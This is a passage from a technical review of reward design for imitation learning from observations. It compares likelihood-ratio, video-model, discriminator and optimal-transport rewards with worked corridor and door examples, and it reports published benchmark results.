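Jaegle and colleagues built this ratio into FORM, the 2021 method from *Imitation by Predicting Observations*. They use two networks that predict the next observation without being given the action. The first, $p^D$, models the expert (the demonstrator) and the second, $p^I$, models the agent (the imitator). The reward is

$$r_t = \log p^D(x_t\mid x_{t-1}) - \log p^I(x_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$

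Training starts with the expert's model, which learns from the recordings and then stays fixed. The agent then acts and stores its experience. At each update, the algorithm draws a batch of stored trajectories, uses the two models to calculate their rewards, improves the policy, and trains the agent's model a little further on the agent's observations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, but here the second term does. Jaegle and colleagues prove that this does no harm. The dependence adds one term to the policy's gradient, which is the average of $\nabla \log q(x)$ over the agent's own sequences:

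$$\sum_x q(x)\,\nabla\log q(x) = \sum_x \nabla q(x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The proof assumes that $p^I$ describes the current policy exactly. In practice, $p^I$ lags slightly behind the policy because the stored experience includes older behaviour, but training was still stable.

The tests of FORM used 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. For each task, an agent trained on the true reward supplied 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The table gives each method's return divided by the expert's, averaged over the tasks. The discriminator is a version of Torabi and colleagues' method.

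| Method | Average share of the expert's return | Worst task |
|---|---|---|
| FORM | 94% | 78% |
| Discriminator | 65% | under 1% |
| Discriminator with a gradient penalty | 95% | 78% |
| Discriminator with a gradient penalty and an information bottleneck | 96% | 91% |
| Cloning with inferred actions | 24% | under 1% |
| Cloning with the expert's real actions | 56% | 7% |

FORM does about as well as the carefully regularised discriminators, and much better than an unregularised one, which fails completely on the three humanoid tasks. But like FORM, a discriminator compares the expert with the agent's current behaviour, so the experiment supports matching distributions in general and doesn't show how much FORM would lose without its second model.

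FORM and the discriminators match slightly different things. An ideal discriminator that sees pairs of states produces

$$\log\frac{p^D(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}{p^I(x_t\mid x_{t-1})} + \log\frac{p^D(x_{t-1})}{p^I(x_{t-1})}.$$

FORM scores only how the agent moves from one state to the next. An agent that has strayed into an unusual state therefore loses further reward only if it moves on in a way the expert wouldn't. Jaegle and colleagues expected this to make FORM less sensitive to irrelevant features, and found that it did in tests with added distractors.

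However, FORM then depends on the expert model's predictions in states the expert never visited. If that model gives a transition a probability close to zero, the reward falls towards minus infinity. Jaegle and colleagues found that moderate regularisation was important for getting useful guidance from the model, and suspect that it prevents this collapse. They also found that the model's likelihood on its training data poorly predicted the agent's performance, so they had to train an agent to find out whether a model gave a good reward.

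### Matching methods on robots in 2026

*PDM* (2026), a method for legged robots, matches the expert's share of time in each state instead of its whole sequences. The KL divergence from the agent's shares to the expert's gives the same reward as an ideal discriminator, $\log(e/a)$, where $e$ and $a$ are here the expert's and agent's discounted shares of time in a state. *PDM* also uses the divergence from expert to agent. The direction matters if the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the agent always goes left. The divergence from agent to expert is then only log 2, or about 0.69, while the divergence from expert to agent is infinite because the agent never goes right.

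Comparing an agent with an expert doesn't require likelihoods. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained a reward network to score the expert's state changes high on average and the learner's accumulated ones low, with a penalty that keeps the score from changing too abruptly. A real robot arm learned from scratch to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, without recorded actions. It succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 12 per cent for a cloned policy that had the actions.

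The reward was only part of the reason for the 82 per cent success rate. Without planning, in which the robot compares possible futures before it acts, success fell to 16 per cent. The 82 per cent also comes from the best saved version in each of three training runs, which Han and colleagues chose by measuring task success. The final versions averaged 68 per cent. On a block-pushing task the drop was larger, from 100 to 62 per cent. Deciding when to stop training therefore still depended on measuring task success, which the method was meant to avoid.

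### VIPER's exploration bonus

VIPER has no model of the agent's own behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues derive the same two terms from the KL divergence, but replace the entropy term with an exploration bonus $b_t$:

$$r_t = \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) + \beta\, b_t.$$

On tasks from the Control Suite, the agent's behaviour collapsed when the bonus had no weight ($\beta = 0$), and giving it more weight improved performance. VIPER's success therefore can't be credited to the likelihood alone.

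But the bonus is not a good estimate of the missing entropy. In this test it came from Plan2Explore, in which several networks predict the outcome of each action and the agent earns more reward where their predictions differ. Other experiments used random network distillation, the novelty bonus on which Random Expert Distillation is based. Both bonuses measure how new a situation is to the agent, and both fade as the agent gathers experience. An agent that imitates the weighted coin, however, needs an entropy term of 0.673 on every toss, no matter how many it has already made.

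Once the networks have learned that one command keeps the agent in its corridor cell and another moves it forward, their predictions agree for both commands. The bonus for either command is then zero, leaving only the plain reward. The agent may have found the predictable goal ahead while exploring, but in a short episode it again scores highest by standing still.

The weight is also hard to interpret. With a true entropy term, the agent matches the expert only when $\beta = 1$. For other values, the best distribution is proportional to $p(x)^{1/\beta}$, so an agent imitating the coin would get heads 69 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 55 per cent at $\beta = 2$. Disagreement between networks has different units from a log-likelihood, so a weight of 1 has no such meaning.

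The agent may have collapsed because it found behaviour that was likelier than the expert's but useless, as the coin example would lead us to expect. Or it may have settled on mediocre behaviour before finding anything better, a danger that Escontrela and colleagues also mention. Comparing the agent's and the expert's returns without the bonus would help to decide between these explanations. If the collapsed agent had a higher log-likelihood than the expert, the problem is the reward itself, whereas a lower one would mean the agent had not explored enough.

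### Diffusion Reward

In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use entropy differently. Their video model is a diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They train it on expert videos to predict the next frame from the previous two. They noticed that its predictions vary less when the past frames come from an expert than when they come from an agent acting at random, so they reward the agent for reaching situations where the predictions vary little.

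Let $c$ be the two past frames and $\hat z$ a next frame that the model generates. The score is

$$r(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}[\log p(\hat z\mid c)] = -H\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

VIPER scores the frame that the agent reaches, but this formula uses only the frames before it. An action can therefore change only the scores of later steps, once its effects are part of the past frames. The entropy term also differs from the one in the KL divergence, because it lowers the agent's reward for variety in the video model's forecasts instead of raising it for variety in the agent's own behaviour.

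This works surprisingly well in the corridor, given a perfect model and one past frame. The expert's next move has an entropy of 0.50 in every cell before the goal and 0 at the goal. Staying and advancing earn the same immediate reward, so the agent has no reason to wait. In a 30-step episode, walking straight to the goal scores −2.5, while standing at the start scores −15. The bench is still a trap because the expert's next move there is nearly certain, but the trap is weaker. A seated agent does better by getting up if at least 46 steps remain, compared with about 1,260 under the log-likelihood reward.

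This result depends on the recordings showing the expert at rest at the goal. More generally, low entropy means that the model's prediction is concentrated on a few outcomes, which can also occur when nothing useful is happening. Huang and colleagues rely on the observation that trained video models tend to give varied forecasts when the past frames are unfamiliar. They scored how different frames generated from the same past look. The score averaged 0.017 for expert videos, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.060 when all of them were. The tendency is clear on average, but the standard deviation for expert videos was about as large as their average, so the variation at any one step is weak evidence of whether the behavior is expert.

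Calculating the entropy exactly is not feasible, so Huang and colleagues estimate a bound on it from a single generated frame. They then subtract the average score of the expert videos and divide by the standard deviation. The complete reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\bar r + \alpha\, r^{\text{novelty}} + r^{\text{task}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the standardised score, the novelty term is random network distillation, and the task term is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They set $\alpha = 0.95$, which gives novelty 19 times the weight of the learned score, although the two have different scales. The exception was a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. There they set $\alpha$ to 0, because a high novelty reward could lead the hand to drop the pen.

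Huang and colleagues tested Diffusion Reward on 10 simulated manipulation tasks, seven from MetaWorld with a gripper and three from Adroit with a many-jointed hand. The video models learned from 20 expert videos for each MetaWorld task and 50 for each Adroit task. All the methods also received the task reward. Diffusion Reward improved on the best competing method by 38 per cent on MetaWorld and 35 per cent on Adroit. VIPER did worse than the novelty bonus alone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the large and varying scale of VIPER's log-likelihoods, which may have outweighed the novelty bonus. Standardising the log-likelihoods helped, but not enough for VIPER to catch up.

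On the two hardest Adroit tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, success fell sharply when either novelty or the learned score was removed. Replacing the entropy with a log-likelihood also made results worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the entropy's better scores on expert videos outside the training set. These results are good evidence that the learned score helps an agent search for success, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a success signal, because every agent also received one.

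### Whether the expert's distribution is the right target

The likelihood ratio stops the agent from standing still, but it also rewards it for copying the expert's pauses. An agent that walks straight down the corridor reaches the goal in 5 steps and scores −8.05. One that pauses like the expert takes 25 steps on average and scores zero. If the designer only wants the agent at the goal, the first agent is better. Similarly, an agent that always passes the obstacle on the left loses 0.69 per episode for never going right, even if it never hits anything.

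*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes matching the expert's reward from matching its distribution. Each demonstration gives the learner a question and one correct answer, though many other answers may also be correct. In the simplest example, every answer to every question is correct, so the learner succeeds without any demonstrations. But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to learn which answers a particular expert prefers.

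A model trained to copy the expert can also answer wrongly when the demonstrations establish a right answer. Suppose a learner must choose between answers A and B, given that either only A is ever correct or both always are. The expert always answers A. A model that maximises likelihood can fit the training data perfectly and still answer B to a new question, since nothing has ruled B out. A learner that selects answers for correctness answers A, which is right in either case.

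Joshi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate reward functions, one of which is true, and each marks every answer as right or wrong. All start with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer that the largest total weight of candidates marks as right. It then sees the expert's answer, but isn't told whether its own was right. It discards the candidates that mark the expert's answer as wrong, and doubles the weight of those that mark the expert's answer as right but its own as wrong. The total weight can't grow, because the candidates that mark the learner's answer as right weigh at least as much as those that mark the expert's as right, so the doubling adds no more than the discarding removes. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function, which can't exceed the starting total of 1,024, so the learner makes at most 10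 mistakes.

This suggests a less demanding aim for a robot, which is to do well under every reward that fits the recordings without copying the expert's pace. The designer would have to know enough about the task to list those rewards. Without any such knowledge, the converse of Ciosek's bound applies, and only an agent that matches the expert's occupancy is sure to do nearly as well as the expert under every possible reward.

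Tasks with several steps are also harder than single questions. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that knowing the reward function is no longer enough once a task has two steps. The reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, and in the worst case the number of interactions the learner needs grows with the number of states. Their algorithm, OVI, instead starts from candidate value functions, which also contain information about what follows each action. It queries the expert about what to do in the states the learner itself reaches.

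An agent can succeed fully without behaving like the expert. In a simulated problem with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI matched the expert's return while its trajectories stayed as far from the expert's as they were at the start. DAgger, a standard method that uses the same kind of expert query but copies the answers, slowly came to resemble the expert and took much longer to reach the same return.

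OVI needs an expert who can answer questions. Viano and colleagues prove that without one, the number of recorded trajectories required can grow with the number of states, even if the learner has only two candidate value functions to choose from and the recordings include actions. An agent that learns only from expert state sequences gets neither actions nor answers to its questions, so it may have to copy more of the expert's behaviour than the task requires.

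## Irrelevant details and unfamiliar routes to success

A predictor trained on whole states or images scores everything in them, including the lighting, scratches on the arm and objects on a shelf, but only a few details matter to the task. The reward can therefore be low for a success that looks unfamiliar, such as pushing a door shut from an unusual angle, and high for a failure that looks familiar, such as leaving the door just short of the latch.

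### Success that looks new

The Atari game Pong shows both players' scores on screen. Escontrela and colleagues trained VIPER's video model on experts who never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every frame. Agents trained on the resulting reward tended to play erratically as soon as the opponent scored. Masking the scoreboard when training the video model generally made their play more stable and improved their results.

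Conceding a point is bad, so the agent should lose some reward at that moment. The problem comes later, when the agent can't take the point back but still needs to learn which moves are good. If the unfamiliar digit in the score lowered the reward by the same amount in every later frame, it wouldn't change which moves earn the most reward. But it can also disturb a neural network's predictions for the rest of the image, and Escontrela and colleagues say that the reward gets noisier at scores that don't appear in the videos.

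Even expert behaviour can score badly if the model hasn't seen that particular recording. Huang and colleagues, who developed Diffusion Reward, compared VIPER's rewards for two sets of expert videos from seven MetaWorld tasks. The model had trained on only one set. Both sets showed optimal behaviour, but the unseen videos received much less reward. The gap narrowed when the researchers replaced the log-likelihood with their entropy score, particularly with a diffusion model.

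While the agent is learning, the reward model scores videos it was not trained on. A designer who expects the agent to match the reward of the training videos could therefore judge a perfect agent to be a poor one. A lower score doesn't harm learning if good behaviour still outscores bad behaviour, but it does if the agent can earn more reward by reproducing a recording than by doing the task well in a new situation. Giving the reward model more past frames may make this worse. Diffusion Reward did slightly worse with four or eight past frames than with one or two, which Huang and colleagues say may be due to overfitting.

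New situations don't always score badly. VIPER produced a usable reward for a tabletop robot without expert recordings of that type of arm doing the task. Its video model had trained on 23 tasks with one type of arm and 30 with another, with 20 tasks in common. The model gave expert videos of the missing pairing of arm and task a higher likelihood than videos of random movement. Both the arm and the kind of movement were familiar from other combinations, whereas a point for Pong's opponent was entirely new.

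### A blocked route

Sometimes the agent can't follow the recordings. Suppose a stool blocks the arm's usual path to the cupboard handle, and the way round takes six moves that no expert made. If the model gives each of these moves a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the familiar moves that follow barely reduce the reward, the detour lowers the total reward by 6 × 6.9, or about 41.

Whether the detour scores higher than waiting in front of the stool depends on how likely the model considers waiting. If the expert never paused there, waiting might also have a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the detour scores higher whenever more than six steps remain. If the expert paused as often as in the corridor example, waiting lowers the score by only 0.223 per step, so the detour scores higher only when at least 186 steps remain. A predictor with a long memory might also assign lower probabilities to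 the familiar moves after the detour because of the strange frames before them.

Xu, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations*, treat a blocked route as a reason to explore. Their controller plans the robot's movements directly, without training on a reward. It finds the recorded state closest to the robot and compares that state's place in the demonstration with a clock. While the robot keeps up, the clock runs and the robot follows the recording. If the robot falls too far behind, the clock stops and the controller gradually widens the search area, mostly to the sides of the route. It considers its last ten plans to avoid repeatedly trying the same places. Once the robot gets past the obstacle, the search area shrinks and the robot returns to the route.

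They tested this in a two-dimensional maze by moving the gaps in the walls after recording the demonstrations. They tried 50 shifted layouts and allowed 1,000 steps to reach the goal. They write that their method would always get through eventually and that methods which retrieve or generate demonstrated movements never would, but they didn't test any of those other methods. The more useful idea is that the controller responds to a lack of progress, because a robot pressed against a wall may be in a familiar place, and familiarity alone wouldn't show that it is stuck. However, the method assumes there is a way through near the recorded route.

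### Failure that looks familiar

Suppose a camera image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. One pixel shows whether the door has latched, with a value of 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The predictor forecasts a latched door, the expert's final posture and the usual lighting. The agent's penalty is the squared error summed over all pixels.

| Final image | Error in the latch pixel | Error in the other pixels | Penalty |
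|---|---|---|---|
| Latched, all else as forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not latched, all else as forecast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Latched, whole room brighter by 0.02 | 0 | 4,095 × 0.02² | 1.64 |
| Latched with the forearm, 40 pixels off by 0.5 | 0 | 40 × 0.5² | 10 |

The change in brightness is about five levels on the usual 256-level scale, which hardly anyone would notice, yet it lowers the reward more than failing to latch the door does. Since the agent doesn't control the lighting, this error mostly adds noise and slows learning. Errors from posture are more serious because the agent does control its posture. If the arm can only latch the door with its forearm, it gets a penalty of 10 for succeeding and 1 for stopping short with its hand on the handle, so it learns to stop short.

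A model that learns a separate tolerance for each pixel would help with the lighting if the lighting varied in the recordings. But such a model weights each pixel by how consistent the expert was, which may have little to do with how important the pixel is. If the expert's posture was as consistent as the latch, the penalty for using the forearm is still ten times the penalty for failing. The designer could give the latch pixel more than ten times the weight of the others, but would have to know which pixel it is.

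Compression can remove the detail that decides success before the data reaches the predictor. In Breakout, the player bounces a small ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Escontrela and colleagues report that a video model with too small a grid of codes fails to represent the ball. Leaving out a few pixels adds very little error for a compressor trained to reproduce whole images. If a frame with the ball near the paddle and a frame without the ball are compressed to the same codes, they get the same reward, however good the predictor is.

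The designer has to trade image detail against length of history, because a finer grid uses more codes per frame. For Atari, VIPER's model turns each 64 × 64 image into 16 × 16 codes, so each code covers about 4 × 4 pixels. Its window of 16 frames then contains 4,096 codes, which would cover 64 frames with an 8 × 8 grid. Escontrela and colleagues warn that a short history leads to short-sighted behaviour.

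A camera can also miss the detail that determines success. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained a simulated arm to lift a banana-shaped object, using a reward model fitted to states labelled with their true reward. The agent dropped the object while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the model kept predicting a high reward. In a stacking task, the agent learned to hide all the objects from the camera.

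Xu and Denil's solution included a test of familiarity. They trained a second network to recognise images similar to the labelled ones, and gave the agent no reward for any other image. The reward then dropped as soon as the gripper left the picture. This is a good use of familiarity, because the test only determines when to rely on another reward that does measure the task. It would be less effective if the gripper were also out of the picture in many of the labelled images.

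### FORM's distractor experiment

*Imitation by Predicting Observations* also tested how well FORM works when the observations contain irrelevant details that differ between the expert and the agent. This test used the same tasks and number of demonstrations as the comparison without these details.

Each observation gained 8 or 16 extra binary values, which were irrelevant to the task and stayed the same throughout an episode. In the demonstrations, the patterns of these values came from a fixed pool of between 1 and 1,000, but during the agent's training any pattern could appear. The task therefore gets harder as the pool shrinks or the number of extra values grows. A pool of 1,000 can include nearly all of the 256 patterns possible with 8 values, but at most 1.5 per cent of the 65,536 possible with 16.

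With 8 noise dimensions, FORM maintained its performance down to a pool of 10, but a discriminator regularised with a gradient penalty was significantly worse by that point. With 16, the discriminator's performance fell further, even with a pool of 100, while FORM still did well on most tasks. The exception was Humanoid Stand, where behaviour cloning performed well despite the noise. Adding an information bottleneck, which had given the best results without distractors, didn't make the discriminators much less sensitive to the noise.

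In the Walker Run task, with 8 noise dimensions and a pool of 10 patterns, agents trained once with a pattern from the demonstrations and once with a new one. FORM's predictions hardly changed, and its agent did well both times. The discriminator's agent behaved very differently depending on the pattern and largely failed.

The paper's explanation is that FORM uses only the conditional probability of each observation given the previous one, whereas a discriminator that takes pairs of observations as input compares their joint probabilities. Because the pattern stays the same throughout an episode, a model can predict it almost perfectly from the previous observation, whichever pattern it is. FORM's models of the expert and the agent therefore both give the pattern a probability close to 1, so it adds almost nothing to the reward.

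For a discriminator, the pattern can outweigh everything else. A random pattern of eight numbers has a 96 per cent chance of being outside a pool of 10. An ideal discriminator would then identify the agent with certainty, and the reward would be minus infinity however well the agent walked. If the pattern is in the pool, it makes up a tenth of the expert's data but only 1/256 of the agent's, so the agent gains log 25.6, or 3.24, at every step for nothing. (The discriminators in this experiment saw single observations instead of pairs, but a single observation is enough to reveal the pattern.)

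FORM's advantage depends on its expert model learning that the pattern doesn't change. With 10 random patterns, nearly every number is 0 in some demonstrations and 1 in others, so the model can learn that each number stays the same. With one pattern, it can't distinguish a number that never changes during an episode from one that is always 0. Pong's scoreboard is like the one-pattern case because the opponent's score was zero in all of VIPER's videos. VIPER also uses conditional probabilities, but its model couldn't learn from those videos that a 1 would stay a 1.

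### Choosing what to compare

The simplest remedy is to leave irrelevant variables out. Masking the scoreboard does this, and Kimura and colleagues did it by scoring only the position of the moving point or the bird. This takes almost no computation and works with any predictor. But the designer has to list what matters, and a mistake can replace one kind of error with the other. If a predictor forecasts only the hand's position, the reward won't penalize unusual lighting, but it also won't reflect whether the door is open.

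Irrelevant details can mislead a discriminator more as the agent improves, as Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and agent attempts, and the expert always succeeds. If the agent always fails, success alone identifies the expert perfectly. If the agent succeeds half the time, a discriminator that relies on success is right 75 per cent of the time, and at a 90 per cent success rate it is right only 55 per cent of the time. But if the table is a different colour in the expert's attempts, that colour still identifies the expert every time, so training increasingly pushes the discriminator to rely on it.

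Xu and Denil observed this in their lifting task. As training went on, an ordinary discriminator still classified its own expert demonstrations as successes, but rejected more and more expert demonstrations that they had kept back. They argue that the agent's attempts are a mixture of successes and failures, and that training shouldn't label them all as failures. If a share $\eta$ of the agent's data are successes that look like the expert's, then

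$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{agent}} - \eta\,L_{\text{expert}},$$

where each $L$ is the average loss from labelling that group as failures. The right-hand side requires no labels for the agent's attempts, so the discriminator can learn to separate success from failure without anyone marking them.

This version still accepted the held-out demonstrations, and its agents reached nearly expert performance at lifting. They also did better than ordinary GAIL when the irrelevant objects on the table had different shapes in the demonstrations. However, the method needs a value for $\eta$. The discriminator tends to classify everything as a failure if $\eta$ is too low and as a success if it is too high. Xu and Denil used a fixed value, found by a search, although the true share rises as the agent improves. The best value depended on the task, so a designer would probably need some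 measure of success to find it.

Żołna and colleagues instead train the discriminator to ignore irrelevant details. They collect a set of expert images and a set of agent images that differ only in such details. The first frames of each episode work well because neither the expert nor the agent has started the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, an extra term in its training objective pushes it to classify them wrongly, so it stops relying on those details.

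Their agents also restart an episode after ten consecutive steps in which the discriminator's score is above its median for the episode so far. This keeps successes rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success to tell the expert from the agent. With 100 human demonstrations per task, the full method reached expert-level performance on four simulated manipulation tasks. GAIL with the same early restarts did worse on all four and failed completely at inserting a block. Agents that learned from the true reward for success, with the demonstrations in their memory, solved only lifting, the easiest task. When the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's, the full method still solved lifting, but GAIL's performance dropped.

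The designer has to find images that contain the irrelevant details and no information about the task, but doesn't have to list every detail. Early frames only show differences that are present from the start. In Pong, they would show a score of zero for both players, so a discriminator wouldn't learn from them to ignore the scoreboard.

### Mutual-information constraints

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If half the images come from the expert and half from the agent, learning an image's source provides one bit of information. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, compress each image into a short list of numbers, then limit the mutual information between these numbers and the image's source. Their discriminator classifies behaviour from four consecutive lists.

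Early in training, only the expert reliably succeeds, so a representation that contains no information about the source would also have to exclude information about success. They therefore limit the information about the source to just under one bit, rather than zero, for the demonstrations and the agent's attempts, and to nearly zero for a second collection of images in which neither the expert nor the agent attempts the task.

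At the first limit of 0.99 bits, a classifier could still name the source correctly about 999 times in 1,000, but the limit made a large difference in Reacher when the expert's surroundings looked different from the agent's. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert, agents scored 0.20 with neither limit, 0.59 with the first and 0.89 with both. The scores were 0.66, 0.68 and 0.90 on a harder task, in which a seven-jointed arm pushes an object and the expert's body and surroundings both differed from the agent's.

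The second limit was therefore responsible for much of the improvement. It requires extra recordings from both environments that show about the same amount of progress towards the goal. If the cupboard door happens to be open in the expert's extra recordings and shut in the agent's, the door angle reveals which environment a recording came from, and the limit will push the representation to leave the angle out.

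### Separated world models

*SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang et al., 2023) separates relevant from irrelevant details by whether they depend on the agent's actions. It trains two models of how the scene changes, only one of which receives the actions. The models are trained to reconstruct each image together, and the one without actions is also trained to reconstruct as much of the image as possible by itself, which keeps the background out of the other model. The discriminator then receives only the action and the state from the model that receives actions.

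The experiments tested this on simulated bodies moving in front of traffic videos. In the hardest version, the agent's background videos differed from the expert's. The table gives the best return each method reached during training, on the same scale from random to expert.

| Method | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the whole image | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
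| Mutual-information constraints | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.47 |
| SeMAIL | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SeMAIL, with actions given to both models | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| SeMAIL, without the background-only reconstruction | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Separating the models clearly helps, and most of the benefit disappears if both models receive the actions. But no method is best on all three tasks, and the background-only reconstruction more than doubles the score on one task while cutting it by more than half on another. To choose a version, a designer would have to try several and measure task success.

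SeMAIL also needs recordings that include the expert's actions. Some things also matter even though the agent can't affect them. A driver has to stop for a red traffic light, for example, though nothing the car does changes it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a distractor can become relevant in certain conditions. A model that receives the agent's actions might well also keep irrelevant details that depend on them, such as the scoreboard in Pong.

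## Doing the demonstrated steps in order, and finishing

A predictor scores one move at a time, so its scores don't show whether the agent has done everything the expert did. Other methods use no predictor and compare the agent's whole episode with a demonstration. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the frames look. One or two demonstrations can be enough. But the designer has to choose which demonstration frame to compare with each of the agent's frames, and that choice determines whether the agent has to finish the task to earn a high reward.

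### Optimal transport

The simplest method compares each of the agent's frames with the demonstration frame that looks most similar. An agent can then earn the full reward by never moving, because its starting position matches the first demonstration frame. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested this method on nine Meta-World tasks, and their agents never succeeded at any of them.

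Optimal transport makes standing still costly by requiring the agent to divide its time equally among the demonstration's frames. Suppose each of the agent's $T$ frames holds $1/T$ of a pile of sand, and each of the demonstration's $T'$ frames has room for $1/T'$ of it. Moving sand from the agent's frame $i$ to the demonstration's frame $j$ costs the amount moved times the distance $c_{ij}$ between the frames. The cheapest plan $\mu^*$ solves

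$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\mu_{ij}=\tfrac1T,\qquad \sum_i\mu_{ij}=\tfrac1{T'},$$

and the reward for the agent's frame $i$ is its share of the cost, with a minus sign:

$$r_i=-\sum_j c_{ij}\,\mu^*_{ij}.$$

In practice, most implementations add an entropy term, which makes the plan easier to compute but blurs it slightly.

Suppose a demonstration shows the cupboard door at 40, 20 and 0 degrees, and the agent moves it from 40 to 10 and then lets it swing back to 20. With the difference in angle as the distance, the costs are:

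| Agent's frame | Demonstration: 40° | Demonstration: 20° | Demonstration: 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 40° | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Step 2: 10° | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 3: 20° | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The plan with the smallest total distance pairs the agent's 40 with the demonstration's 40, 10 with 0, and 20 with 20. The distances are 0, 10 and 0, each weighted by one third, so the return is about −3.3. An agent that holds the door at 40 degrees throughout must still be matched to all three demonstration frames, so its return is −(0 + 20 + 40)/3, or −20.

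But an agent that moves the door from 40 to 20 to 10 degrees also gets −3.3, even though its door is still closing and the first agent's has started to open again. Optimal transport can't distinguish them because it treats each episode as an unordered collection of frames. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, point out a second problem. The optimal transport plan depends on the whole episode, so the same early move can earn different rewards depending on what the agent does later, which may make learning less stable.

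### Three counterexamples

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three small grid-world examples in which matching frames fails to reward the right behaviour. The paper treats all the demonstration frames as subgoals that the agent has to reach in order.

In the first example, one agent visits the subgoals clockwise, as in the demonstration, and another visits them counter-clockwise. Optimal transport gives both the same reward.

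The second example concerns dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that stretches one sequence to fit another. It pairs the two sequences' first frames and their last frames, and never moves backwards through the demonstration. But it can match any number of the agent's frames to the same demonstration frame. In the grid, an agent that stops at the second subgoal gets the same reward as one that completes them all.

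The door example shows why. Suppose two agents have brought the door to 20 degrees and can move it 5 degrees per step. The first moves it through 15, 10 and 5 degrees, which are 5, 10 and 5 degrees from the nearest demonstration frame, and then leaves it at 0, losing 20 in total. The second holds it at 20 degrees and loses nothing until its last frame, when it loses 20 because that frame has to match the shut door. If the agents could move the door only 2 degrees per step, finishing would lose 50 and waiting would still lose 20, so waiting would score higher. The agent would then wait even though no predictor has learned that the expert usually stays put.

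The third example concerns TemporalOT, which Fu and colleagues designed to account for the order of frames. It compares short runs of frames instead of single frames, and lets the agent's frame $i$ match only demonstration frames from $i-k$ to $i+k$. This assumes that the agent and the demonstrator move at about the same speed. In the grid, the demonstrator covers several cells between frames, while the agent can move only one cell per step. An agent that spends two steps at each early subgoal and runs out of time scores higher than one that makes steady progress and finishes.

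Suppose a recording shows the door at 40 degrees for four frames and shut in the fifth, because the demonstrator slammed it. An agent that can move the door only 10 degrees per step must start immediately to finish in time. Its frames then differ from the demonstration's by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 0 degrees, an average of 12. If it waits as long as the demonstrator did, only the last frame differs, by 30 degrees, so the average is 6 and waiting scores higher even though it leaves the door open.

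Fu and colleagues measured the effect of demonstration speed by removing frames. On a task in which a robot arm puts a ball through a hoop, TemporalOT's success rate was 94 per cent at the original speed, 92 per cent at double speed, 77 per cent at triple speed and 44 per cent at quadruple speed.

### How much order contributes

With demonstrations at the original speed, Fu and colleagues' agents succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts across nine Meta-World tasks. Agents trained with plain optimal transport succeeded in 36 per cent with the better of two discount factors, and agents rewarded only for success succeeded in 21 per cent.

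Dong and colleagues found a much smaller difference on nine Meta-World tasks, with 50 per cent for TemporalOT and 44 per cent for optimal transport. They also compared each of the agent's frames with the demonstration frame from the same moment and smoothed the rewards over time, which reached 49 per cent without a transport plan. They conclude that agents that have to explore learn little or nothing without some constraint on timing. Their optimal transport results don't fit this, because optimal transport ignores order and still did fairly well. The nearest-frame reward may have failed mainly because it doesn't require the agent to match every part of the demonstration.

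Order mattered less when agents learned from fixed datasets. With one learning algorithm, the nearest-frame reward, optimal transport, TemporalOT and the same-moment comparison all scored between 752 and 759 in total across nine locomotion datasets. Even meaningless rewards can work on such datasets, so these similar scores are weak evidence that order is unimportant. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 20, the two rewards that ignore order did worse.

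### ORCA

Huey and colleagues' alternative, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), keeps a record of how well the agent has covered the demonstration so far. They first turn the distance between the agent's frame at step $t$ and demonstration frame $j$ into a number between 0 and 1,

$$P_{t,j}=e^{-\lambda d(o_t,\tilde o_j)},$$

which they interpret as the probability that the agent is at subgoal $j$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly this probability falls with distance. The coverage $C_{t,j}$ measures how well the agent has reached the first $j$ subgoals in order by step $t$:

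$$C_{t,j}=\max\big(P_{t,j}\,C_{t,j-1},\; C_{t-1,j}\big).$$

For the first subgoal, coverage is the highest $P_{t,1}$ so far. For each later subgoal, the agent keeps its earlier coverage unless it improves on it by being close to that subgoal after covering the previous ones.

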